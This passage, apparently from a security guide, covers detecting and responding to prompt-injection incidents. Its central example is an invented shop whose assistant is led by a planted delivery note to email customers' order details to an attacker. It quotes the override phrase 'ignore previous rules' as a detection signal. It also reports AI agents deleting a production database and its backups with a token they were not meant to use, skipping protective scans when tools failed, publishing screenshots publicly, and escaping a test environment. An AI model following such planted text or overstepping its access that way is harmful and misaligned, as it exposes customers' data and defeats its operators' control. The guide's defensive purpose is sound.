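During an attack, a complete log helps only if something draws attention to it. David C advises watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. David C also says a team should work out in advance what normal operation looks like and what an attacker would want. The map and test plan from the security review already cover the attacker's goals, but the shop still needs to work out what it would see in each case.

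| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | Response at the invented shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | Someone is refining an attack | A customer mistyped an order number | Stop refunds after 20 refusals in an hour |
| A new destination for data | The feature is sending data to an outsider | A customer changed their email address | Wake the on-call engineer if the address isn't on the account |
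| An unusual sequence of actions, such as a refund without an order check | An attacker fooled the model, or a control broke | A new release changed the order of the steps | Wake the on-call engineer |
| A memory write caused by outside content | Someone is planting text for a later session | A customer asked for replies in French | Check a sample each day, and block any value not on the approved list |
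| A complaint from a user | The controls and the other alerts all missed something | The customer misread the reply | Wake the on-call engineer if it mentions another person's data |

Failed calls won't reveal an attack that works the first time, because it doesn't produce any. The other signals in the table can catch some of these attacks, since they depend on what the feature did and not on whether a control refused it. Complaints matter most for false promises, which none of the other signals would reveal.

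Zhang and colleagues propose further signals, several of which are easy to check. One is a tool returning an unexpected kind of answer, such as a paragraph where the code expects yes or no. Another is a single document that keeps turning up in retrieval for unrelated sessions, since an attacker may have written it to match as many questions as possible. They also suggest looking for invisible characters and for commands such as "ignore previous rules". Invisible characters are reasonably strong evidence of an attack because few customers type them on purpose, but commands are weaker evidence because honest customers use similar phrases.

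Microsoft advises teams to establish a baseline of ordinary behaviour and alert on departures from it. The shop can start measuring the baseline while its assistant is still drafting replies for staff to send. It should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks, and expect more refund requests after Christmas.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare compared with honest emails, and this makes even an accurate detector look bad. Suppose one of the shop's 5,000 daily emails is hostile. A detector catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day it raises 0.9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

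0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × 4,999) ≈ 1.8%

An employee who spends three minutes on each alarm would need more than two and a half hours a day, and would usually find one attack or none. After a few weeks, they would probably start closing alarms without reading them. The next table shows what happens if the shop improves the detector or receives more attacks.

| Hostile emails a day | Share of hostile emails caught | Share of honest emails flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
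|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1.0 | 50 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 5 | 15% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 50 | 27% |

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of flagged emails that are real attacks. Flagging fewer legitimate emails raises it much more, but a detector cautious enough to do this will often miss more attacks.

A second signal can reduce false alarms. Suppose that half of the hostile emails the detector flags also lead to a refused tool call, compared with one in 200 of the legitimate emails it flags. If the shop raises an alarm only when both happen, it gets about five alarms a week, and roughly three of them are real. However, it then misses more than half of the attacks, including any that succeed without a refusal. The shop could use the combined signal to wake someone at night, and the detector alone to decide which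 sessions to store for longer.

Somebody also has to answer the alarms. OpenAI stops its own research runs by default if staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The shop could automatically stop refunds when nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm within ten minutes. A false alarm would then delay some refunds until morning. Customers can tolerate this a few times a year, but not every night.

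### Microsoft's detection playbook

In March 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for detecting what it calls prompt abuse, a term that covers direct and indirect injection as well as attempts to extract sensitive data. It has five steps:

1. Gain visibility: find out which AI tools employees use and which sensitive files those tools can reach.
2. Monitor prompt activity: log interactions with sensitive data and look for unusual behaviour.
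3. Secure access: restrict the tools and devices that can reach internal material.
4. Investigate and respond: connect the AI records with web addresses and file access, then block accounts or change permissions.
5. Maintain oversight: update the list of approved tools, extend the monitoring and train employees to question AI output.

Microsoft describes a scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to a trusted news site and asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise the article. The link ends with a # sign and an instruction to describe the article as highly negative. Browsers do not send the part of an address after the # to the website, so the site's logs would not contain the instruction. But the AI tool copies the whole address into its prompt. The analyst gets a slanted summary, although nobody has broken into any system and no data has left the company.

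The scenario is a good argument for logging the full prompt, which may be the only record of the instruction. It also shows a weakness in monitoring, because software can't easily recognise a negative summary of a news article as an anomaly, and Microsoft itself says that prompt abuse may leave no obvious trace. Removing everything after the # before the address reaches the model is a more dependable fix, and the playbook recommends tools that do this. Its claim that, with the second step in place, "hidden instructions cannot mislead summaries" is too strong, because an attacker could put the same instruction in the article.

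Every step relies on Microsoft's security products, and the first and third mainly concern employees who use other companies' AI tools. The fictional shop builds its own feature and has already mapped what that feature can reach, so it would gain most from the second and fourth steps. Companies that run Microsoft's assistants can also use a June follow-up, *See What Happened*. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes it as a workflow for reconstructing incidents in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI.

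### Off switches, from one tool to the whole feature

An off switch is a tested way to disable a tool, a data source or the whole feature without releasing new software. A single switch for everything is simple to build but disruptive to use. If the shop turned off its assistant and each email took an employee four minutes, a day's mail would need 333 hours of work, or more than 40 people. Whoever has authority to use the switch would hesitate. Separate switches for individual tools and data sources let them stop the harm and keep most of the service running.

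| Switch at the invented shop | What customers see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | "A member of staff will review your refund." | Call the refund tool directly with the feature's credentials, and check that no payment leaves |
| Attachments, or another data source | A request to describe the problem in the email itself | Send an attachment containing a distinctive word, and check that the word never appears in a logged prompt |
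| Memory | Replies in the default language, without saved preferences | Save a preference, turn memory off, and check that a new session neither reads nor changes it |
| Automatic sending | A slower reply, because staff send each draft | Send test emails, and check that the mail server records nothing from the assistant's account |
| The whole assistant | A fixed message with a realistic waiting time and a phone number for urgent safety questions | Check that the provider records no new requests and that the test emails reach the staff queue |

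When a feature is switched off, code should show customers a fixed message, since a model that has just misbehaved shouldn't be trusted to write one. The switches should also preserve evidence. For example, turning memory off must not erase the saved preferences that an investigator will want to read.

The code that carries out an action has to check the off switch immediately before each action. An instruction in the system prompt does not count as an off switch. A switch that works only for new sessions may let an agent finish a long task it has already started. Queued refunds need the same check, or the shop could keep paying for hours after someone believes payments have stopped.

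The code should block sensitive actions if it can't reach the off switch. A fault in the switch would then also stop legitimate refunds. The shop can limit the disruption by applying this rule only to refunds and automatic sending, so the assistant can still draft replies.

### How fast a switch should work

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives one benchmark for an off switch. The company's central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system covers OpenAI's research, including model training and testing, but not its customer products. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system also stops output if the switch itself goes down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and that OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

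The shop's assistant handles about two emails in 35 seconds, so an off switch that takes effect in that time would be fast enough. But if its code cached the results of permission checks for an hour, the assistant could process another 208 emails after someone turned it off. The team can find such delays by switching the assistant off while it is busy and measuring the time until its last action.

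That measurement leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that during a September incident, an OpenAI employee acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand. The shop should therefore test the automatic triggers as well as the buttons, for instance by making 20 improper refund requests on the test copy and checking that the code stops refunds.

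Testing the switches every month, and after any change to the tools or permissions, would catch most of those that have stopped working. Most tests can run on the test copy, but the live system may have different settings, so the shop should also try each small switch on the live system at a quiet hour, using a dummy customer. At least one test should assume that the company's usual login system is down, since engineers need another way to reach the switches if they can't sign in. Each test should end by turning the function back on with requests waiting. If 300 refunds have built up overnight, the code should check each one again and apply the daily cap, instead of paying them all at once.

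## Handling an incident from first alert to restored service

An alarm or complaint describes a symptom, such as a strange refund or a customer who has received someone else's address. Responders begin with triage, a quick assessment of whether harm is still going on, how serious it is and what probably caused it. They stop the harm first, then use the probable cause to decide where to look. They also have to find everyone the harm reached, repair what they can and bring the feature back safely.

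### Telling an attack from a fault

Responders can often tell the likely causes apart within minutes by using the log to compare the model's input with its output and with what the code did.

| Probable cause | What the log shows | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The odd action matches something in untrusted content | Search everything the model read for the address, amount or name it used |
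| Hallucination | The output contains a detail that appears in nothing the model read | Run the same search and find no match |
| Ordinary bug | The model's output was reasonable, but the code fetched, sent or displayed the wrong thing | Compare the raw output with the tool's result, then call the tool without the model |
| The agent's own mistake | The model chose a harmful action that neither the task nor any content called for | Read the steps before the action, looking for an error or an obstacle |

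The checks can mislead responders when the feature saved hostile text as a note days earlier. A session that acts on that false note seems to be following the company's own records, so responders also need to find out who wrote the note.

Suppose a customer complains that an online writing assistant has shown her a stranger's tenancy agreement, with names and a street address. A screenshot can't show whether the model made up the agreement, repeated one from its training data, found one on a public website, or received another customer's file from the company's code. Responders can search the session's log for a distinctive sentence from the agreement. If the model read that sentence, the log should identify the file and its owner. If the model wrote it without reading it, they should check whether the agreement exists anywhere in the company's storage. If the sentence isn't in the model's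 output, the code probably displayed an answer from another session. Until they know the cause, they should treat the complaint as a leak, because a delay could harm a real person.

Secrets can also leak without an attack. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all of the computer's environment variables, which are shared program settings that often include passwords, and leaked live passwords. By the assistant's own account, it leaked production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files in 10 sessions.

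A responder who looked only for hostile text would find none and might close the case, even though the company would have to replace those passwords whatever the cause. The assistant's admission is a useful lead, but the responder still has to check it against the logs, because a model can leave out a session or make one up.

### Grading severity

OWASP's severity rating works for both cases because it doesn't require an attacker. The highest score sets the overall severity. Leaked production passwords would justify a 4 for data, so the coding assistant's leak would be critical.

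OWASP assesses an incident's spread separately, as its "blast radius", which covers the models, data, applications and decisions affected. The invented shop could simplify this by scoring spread together with data and actions.

| Score | Data exposed | Actions taken | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A wrong reply that staff can correct | One session |
| 2 | A customer's details, seen only by staff who did not need them | Improper refunds within the daily cap | Several sessions, all finished |
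| 3 | One customer's details sent to another customer | Promises or payments that staff can only partly undo | Hostile text in saved notes or documents |
| 4 | Several customers' details, or anyone's details in an attacker's hands | Serious harm that nobody can undo | Sessions still reading the hostile text, or nobody knows |

Responders have to choose a score before they know much. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wants the score to reflect the model's potential access too, but taken literally, that would make almost every alarm about a powerful agent critical. A workable compromise is to score the worst outcome that fits the evidence, then lower the score as responders use the logs to rule out outcomes. The tenancy agreement would start at 3 and drop to 1 if it turned out to be fictional. The score also determines how often the team updates managers. OWASP suggests hourly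 updates for a critical incident and daily ones for the level below.

### Containing the harm without destroying evidence

Hostile text persists in different places in different systems, so CoSAI varies containment with the type of system. The table builds on its advice.

| What the feature has | First move | Copy before clearing anything | What may still cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Suspend the attacker's session and account, and filter the wording that worked | The conversation, system prompt version and model settings | The same attack from another account |
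| Memory | Stop every session from reading or writing saved text | All saved entries, with the origin and time of each | Open sessions that have already loaded the text |
| Retrieval | Take the suspect source out of the search index | The document, its index entry and the searches that returned it | Copies in other documents and stored answers |
| Tools (an agent) | Disable the tool that did the harm and stop its queue | The queue, the tool's log and the records it changed | Another tool that can do the same thing |

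For a simple chatbot, CoSAI also suggests lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much the output varies. This makes the model more consistent, but it helps little if the model consistently follows the attacker's instructions.

CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, which is hard to do when a feature leaks another record every few minutes or when responders are trying to meet OWASP's 15-minute target. They can mostly avoid this conflict by stopping the leak first and deleting data only after copying it. They can disable a tool or block access to the memory at once, because neither step destroys data. CoSAI's containment steps for a model with memory also include resetting the memory and purging conversation histories, but these should wait until someone has made a copy and recorded who made it, when, and where it is. A company that rents its model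 should also write down the exact version and ask the provider to preserve its records.

Switching off a protective tool can make an agent more dangerous. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made tools fail on purpose while agents worked with files, uploads and databases. In one example, an agent should scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, but may upload it unscanned if the scanner is down. Agents went on without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally when the failures targeted protective tools, compared with 9 of 247 when the failures were random. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent still finished its task, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

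The protections in those runs depended on the agent following a procedure. When Ma and colleagues had code check the protection before each sensitive action, they saw no violations in 576 runs. Responders should therefore never disable a check while the action it protects is still enabled. After disabling a tool, they should test whether the agent can get the same result another way, such as through an ordinary email.

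### Finding every affected session

To establish the scope of an incident, responders need to know which sessions read the hostile content, what those sessions could see and what they did. It helps to run two searches, one for every session that read the email, note or document containing the hostile content, and one for every session that used the attacker's address, account or link. A session that appears only in the first search may have read the text without acting on it, while one that appears only in the second may have acted on another copy that nobody has found yet.

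One session can also pass hostile text to another. If a session saved a summary of the hostile document, every session that read the summary belongs on the list, and so does anything those sessions saved. The team repeats the search until it finds nothing new. People may also have acted on bad output, for example by rejecting a claim because of a false summary. OWASP counts those decisions as part of the blast radius. According to CoSAI, web server and database logs can fill gaps in the feature's own records.

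Searching only the company's own systems can miss most of a leak. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that GitHub's command-line program could not attach an image to a proposed code change. When developers asked for before-and-after pictures, agents created public repositories (online project folders), put the screenshots there and linked to them.

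In 93% of the cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so checking the company's account would not find it. Tools that scan for leaked passwords didn't help either, because they only read text, not pictures. A team investigating an agent therefore has to list every account the agent could use, including employees' personal accounts.

### Removing, revoking and undoing

Once the team knows the scope, it has to remove every copy of the hostile text except one, kept with the evidence where no model can read it. Besides the original email or document, copies may be in notes, summaries, the search index, stored answers, open conversations and queued tasks. Backups need a label with the time the text arrived, so that nobody restores the text by accident.

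If a session exposed a password, responders should cancel every credential the session could read, issue new ones and check whether anyone used the old ones in the meantime. Deleting the password from the current file leaves it in the git history, which keeps earlier versions of a project's files, and a stranger may already have copied it. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports on a search of public repositories by the security company Apiiro. When developers told the coding tool Claude Code not to ask again, it stored secrets in a local settings file. Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files and another 1,160 in shared settings, chat transcripts and git history.

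How much the team can undo depends on the action. Staff can correct a saved preference or cancel a queued refund. They can ask for a refund back after paying it, though they may not get it. They can't take back an address that the product has disclosed to a stranger. Recovering deleted data depends on having a backup that the agent couldn't reach. GitGuardian, a security company, reports that in April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software service for the car trade, and all its volume-level backups. The agent had come across mismatched credentials in a test environment, decided to fix the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, far less time than any response team would need to shut the agent off.

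Repairs are safest when staff or ordinary code make them from a list that a second person has checked. An agent that has just issued the wrong refunds shouldn't choose which ones to reverse.

CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with criteria, approvals and closer monitoring for each phase. Before each phase, the team can replay the original attack and several rewordings on a test copy. Some of these may still manipulate the model, so the test should pass only if code blocks the harmful action every time. OWASP also calls for a complete audit of the restored model's behaviour. A company that rents its model can approximate this audit by running its full set of automated attacks and harmless tasks.

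### The invented incident on the clock

Three weeks after releasing its assistant to all customers, the fictional shop adds a tool called "forward to courier" without a security review. When a customer reports a late parcel, the tool emails the order details to the courier. It also saves free-text delivery notes under the name of the customer who supplied them, and shows them to the model whenever another order uses the same courier. The shop leaves the question of why its safeguards allowed this to the post-incident review.

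On a Tuesday morning, an attacker who has bought a $6 spatula under a false name emails the shop. The attacker writes that the courier's claims desk has moved and gives a new address for order details. The assistant saves this as a note.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 08:31 | The hostile email arrives, and the assistant saves the false note |
| 08:44 | A customer asks about a late parcel, and the assistant sends her order details to the attacker's address |
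| 14:20 | Another customer writes to the address that only people read. A caller who knew her order number has demanded a $3 redelivery fee |
| 14:31 | The support lead finds the forwarded message in the log, sees that the address isn't the courier's and declares an incident |
| 14:36 | The on-call engineer finds no off switch for the new tool and turns off the whole assistant |
| 14:40 | The engineer calls the tool directly with a dummy order, and an email still leaves |
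| 14:44 | The tool's queue sends out the 41st customer's details |
| 14:47 | The engineer cancels the tool's mail credential, and a second direct call fails |
| 14:50 | The engineer copies the notes, the queue, the logs and the mail server's records |
| 15:20 | The team begins searching for affected sessions |
| 17:30 | The team has removed the hostile text and labelled the backups |
| 18:00 | The assistant starts drafting replies again, for staff to send |

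The support lead rates the incident 4 because several customers' details have gone to an attacker. Containment takes 16 minutes from the declaration, one minute over the target. The engineer's test at 14:40 matters more than that minute, because without it the team would have believed the leak was over while the tool kept working through its queue.

The engineer searches for the note's identifier and finds 63 sessions in which the assistant read it. The assistant forwarded order details in 41 of them and passed the other 22 to staff because the customer hadn't given an order number. A search of the mail server's records for the attacker's address finds the same 41. The engineer then looks for any other note that mentions a new address for a courier, and finds one saved at 13:10 from a different account. It has different wording, a different address and the name of a smaller courier, so a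 search for the first note's exact text would have missed it. The assistant hasn't read this note in any session yet.

Each session could open only the signed-in customer's orders, so the attacker received the details of only 41 customers. Every message contained a name, a delivery address, a phone number and a list of items. Because the false note could have affected more than forwarding, the team also checks the refunds from all 63 sessions and finds nothing wrong.

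Nobody can recall the emails, so the shop reports the attacker's two addresses to the companies that host them and asks the courier to refuse any change of delivery address for the 17 affected parcels still on their way. On reading the 41 replies, the shop also finds that the assistant told each customer the courier would contact them, which made the fraudulent calls more believable. The shop has to correct that when it notifies the customers.

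About 700 emails are waiting by six o'clock. The assistant drafts roughly 208 replies an hour, and each takes a minute to check, so checking them requires four people. The risk owner named in the launch record approves each further step.

| When | What returns | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 18:00 | Drafts for staff to send | In 200 replays of the attack on the test copy, no message goes to an outsider |
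| Wednesday, 09:00 | Automatic replies, with saved notes switched off | Staff have found no trace of the false addresses in the overnight drafts |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Refunds | Every refund since Tuesday morning follows the returns policy |
| After the post-incident review | Forwarding to couriers | Code takes the address from a fixed list, and the tool has passed a security review |

Restoring full service within OWASP's eight-hour target would have meant turning automatic replies back on by 22:31, before staff had checked many drafts. The shop should define that target as the time needed to restore a safe, limited service.

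### Where the Coalition's playbook stops

CoSAI's framework contains a ready-made playbook for prompt injection. It has six steps:

1. Software called a prompt sanitiser scans users' input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates.
2. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds something, responders identify which of those channels the attack came through.
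4. They respond according to the channel. After an attack through user input, they suspend the session and a person reviews its prompt history. After one through a document, they filter, re-rank or remove the document. After one through the configuration, they take the agent offline and start a security review.
5. They alert the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, and send it a trace of what happened.
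6. They record the event in a register, and the playbook ends.

In the invented incident, the playbook would probably have ended at the second step, because the hostile email contained a false statement about a courier and no phrase that would appear on a list of known attacks. A real response can't depend on scanning for such phrases, because an incident often begins with a complaint about harm. The playbook needs a second starting point for those cases.

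Even if the scan had caught the email, suspending the attacker's session would not have stopped other customers' sessions from reading the saved note. The branch for documents has a similar gap, since removing a document doesn't stop a session that has already read it. By the time someone made the final log entry, nobody would have looked for the 41 customers, cancelled the tool's credential or corrected the replies. The playbook has no steps for finding out what data an attack exposed, revoking credentials, reversing actions or restoring service.

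CoSAI's separate playbook for attacks on memory would have served the shop better. Responders following it suspend access to the poisoned entries, send analysts a snapshot, compare the entries with earlier harmless ones, and then delete or relabel them. If the attack has changed how the agent plans its work, they reset or retrain the agent. These steps would have removed the false note, but this playbook doesn't include a step for tracing how earlier sessions used the note either.

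Other parts of the framework include instructions to estimate the scope, identify affected users and data, and replace keys, but a responder at night may open only the page with the right title. The playbook is supposed to be machine-readable, in a standard format called CACAO, but it relies on a "decision" step that is missing from CoSAI's list of CACAO step types. A company will have to adapt the playbook before software can run it, and can add the missing steps between the alert and the log entry at the same time.

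### Agents that repair their own incidents

Sixteen minutes is quick for people, but software can act faster, so researchers have tried to automate the whole response. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent detect an incident, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Developers write rules in plain language, each with three parts. The trigger names the tool whose use activates the rule. The check describes the harm, for example that the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The last part describes the repair, such as deleting the copy and confirming that no other sensitive files are exposed.

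After each use of a tool, the agent itself decides whether a relevant check describes what has just happened. If it does, the agent carries out the repair and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future. Xiao and colleagues tested this with agents running on GPT-5, and people judged whether an incident had really happened and whether the response had worked. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

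| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that allowed a repair | 535 (94%) |
| Controls a robot in a simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Operates a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

On average, the agents took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and 11 to 26 seconds to repair it. In 445 of the 567 coding incidents, there was no repair to attempt, often because the agent had already done something irreversible, such as posting a sensitive file online.

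Few of the tests involved an attacker. The researchers gave the coding agent its risky instructions directly. Hostile content planted by someone else could appear only in the browser tests, which account for 47 of 757 incidents (6%). Of those 47, 25 came from the categories most clearly about deception: phishing websites, phishing emails and "induced text". The agent detected 23 of these and repaired 22. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and none of the attackers had adapted their text to get past AIR.

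The design has a deeper problem with prompt injection, because the agent that an attacker has fooled also judges whether something has gone wrong. When it does so, it sees part of its recent work, which may include the hostile text. At the invented shop, a rule might check whether the assistant had sent order details to anyone except the courier. The assistant would consult its notes, one of which lists the new address as the courier's, and would probably find no violation. An attacker could also add that the security team had already approved the change. The agent writes the new blocking rule as well, so hostile text might influence that too.

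Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons. They suggest that the agent report its confidence and refer doubtful cases to a person. This should help with difficult cases, but an agent misled by a false note may still report high confidence.

AIR looks more useful for mistakes without an attacker, such as the coding assistant that leaked passwords, since no one is trying to influence the check in those sessions. But harmless tasks took 40% to 44% longer with AIR. It raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, which would interrupt about 175 emails a day at the invented shop. When GPT-5 instead of developers wrote the rules, the detection rate fell to 85% for the coding agent, and some rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

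The shop could keep AIR's structure of triggers, checks and prepared repairs without relying on the assistant's judgement. Code can compare each recipient with a fixed list of couriers and disable the forwarding tool at the first mismatch. For harms that code can't recognise, such as a false promise, a separate model could compare each reply with the returns policy without reading the customer's email or the saved notes. That model could still make mistakes, so an alarm from it should only pause the reply, and a person should handle the repair.

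## Whom to notify and when

By Tuesday evening, the invented shop knows that a false note led its assistant to email 41 customers' order details to an attacker, and it has to work out whom to tell. Most of the laws that could apply don't mention AI. Their requirements depend on what data leaked, how much harm the leak could do and what kind of company lost the data, so a prompt injection that leaks an address falls under the same rules as a spreadsheet emailed to the wrong person.

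| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Any company that decides how to use personal data and is based in the EU or sells to people there | Loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the authority; "without undue delay" to people at high risk | In force since 2018 |
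| US state breach laws | Companies that hold residents' data | Someone obtains listed data, such as a name with a Social Security number | Varies; 30 days to tell residents in California and New York | In force in all 50 states |
| NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An incident that causes severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | In force through national laws, which some states passed late |
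| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; two further reports | In force since January 2025 |
| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | A cyber security incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material | In force since December 2023 |
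| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure | Organisations in sectors such as power, water and transport | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Binds companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
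| California's frontier-model law, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |

CISA missed an earlier date for its final rule and last scheduled it for May 2026, so a company in one of those sectors should check the rule's status before relying on any summary. The response plan should also record when a lawyer last checked each row.

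### The laws an ordinary feature is likely to meet

The GDPR applies to the most AI features, and it covers accidents as well as attacks. Sending a real customer's address to a stranger is a breach whether the cause is a hostile email, a model error or a bug in the code. Sending an address that the model made up isn't a breach if the address belongs to nobody. The company must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those too minor to report.

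The EU may soon relax the deadline. A proposal described by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) would give companies 96 hours instead of 72, and require a report to the authority only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the EU's data protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). For now, companies' duties have not changed (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026).

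The proposal also deals with duplicate reports. One incident at a bank can fall under the GDPR, DORA and other rules, each with its own form and recipient. The European Commission wanted a single EU portal for all of them. White reports that the member states prefer national portals.

Most US state notification laws apply only to a name combined with something a thief could use to impersonate the person, such as a Social Security number, a driving licence number or the login for a financial account. They usually don't cover a name with a delivery address, a phone number and a list of kitchen goods. The shop would have to notify people in many states if its assistant had read out saved passwords.

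Whether NIS2 and DORA apply depends on the company's sector. Neither covers a shop that sells its own kitchen goods, though NIS2 covers larger online marketplaces where other traders sell. NIS2 also covers couriers, but nobody accessed the courier's systems in the invented incident. The shop has no investors, and a leak of 41 addresses would hardly matter to them if it did.

### Why the AI laws mostly do not apply

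The title of Article 73 of the EU AI Act suggests that it covers prompt-injection incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* reproduces the wording, which requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between its AI system and the harm, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike in a contract for a rented model, "provider" here means the company that puts the finished AI system on the market, which for a product feature is usually the product company. A business that only uses the system is a deployer and, according to the law firm Freshfields, must take over the provider's duties if the provider does not answer it within 24 hours.

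Most product features fall outside this notification duty because it covers only serious incidents involving high-risk systems. A system is high-risk, broadly, if it is a safety part of a regulated product or is used for a listed purpose such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. In *Responding to AI Incidents*, Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll summarise serious incidents as those involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would be high-risk, but a candidate cheating their way to an interview would hardly be a serious incident. The shop's support assistant is not high-risk.

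The duty to report incidents under Article 73 has not started either. The amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Strictly, it postponed the chapter that defines those systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Latvia's central bank nevertheless gives the same two dates for incident reports in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, and lists the Commission's guidance on those reports as a draft. Older checklists may give the wrong date, since law firms such as Latham & Watkins expected in 2025 that the guidance would apply from August 2026.

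Once Article 73 applies to a company, it must notify the authorities before it investigates an incident in any way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. Rewriting the system prompt to see whether the attack still works could break this rule, unless the team tests the change on a copy.

The developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, they agree to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about an incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but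 may not require reports in future cases.

California's law also applies only to model developers, and its definition of a critical safety incident covers catastrophic events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. A company that uses a provider's model therefore doesn't have to report a leaked customer address under this law.

### When the logs cannot show a disclosure

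An investigation may establish that a model could have disclosed data without establishing that it did. A vulnerability alone is not a breach under the GDPR. If PromptArmor shows that an assistant could leak files, but complete logs show that nobody tried to exploit the flaw, the company should fix it but has no breach to report. Deciding whether to notify is harder when an attack occurred and the logs are incomplete.

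The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has published worked examples of breach notification. In one, someone loses an unencrypted USB stick. Nobody can tell whether a stranger read it, but the company must report the loss anyway, because the data has left its control. In a ransomware example, the Board warns that if the attacker could have altered the logs, a missing log entry does not prove that no data was taken. The same would be true if an AI feature could edit its own logs.

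For prompt injection, the answer depends on which part of the record is missing.

| What the logs show | What they cannot show | Reasonable treatment under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The model read hostile text but opened no customer's record | Nothing relevant | No disclosure; log it as an attempt |
| The model read hostile text and a customer's record | Whether the reply or tool call carried the data out | Presume disclosure, and report unless a risk to that customer is unlikely |
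| The model read hostile text | Which records it opened | Count everyone whose record the session could open |
| The feature was vulnerable | Whether hostile text ever arrived | Investigate further, and write down the reasons for the decision |

The rows differ in who has to prove what. Under the GDPR, a company must report a breach unless a risk to people is unlikely, and it must be able to justify that conclusion. A lack of logs doesn't justify it. In the US, many state laws require evidence that someone acquired the data, while others, including New York's, also cover unauthorised access. Federal health-privacy rules presume a breach unless the company shows a low probability that anyone compromised the data.

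Suppose the invented shop had lost its mail server's records and the tool's log. It would know that 63 sessions read the false note, but not that only 41 of them forwarded anything, so it would have to warn 63 people. In the first design, where each session could open every customer's record, it might have had to warn all its customers. Limiting what a session can reach also limits how many people the company must contact when it can't reconstruct a failure. Meta had to work from a similar upper bound after the Instagram attack.

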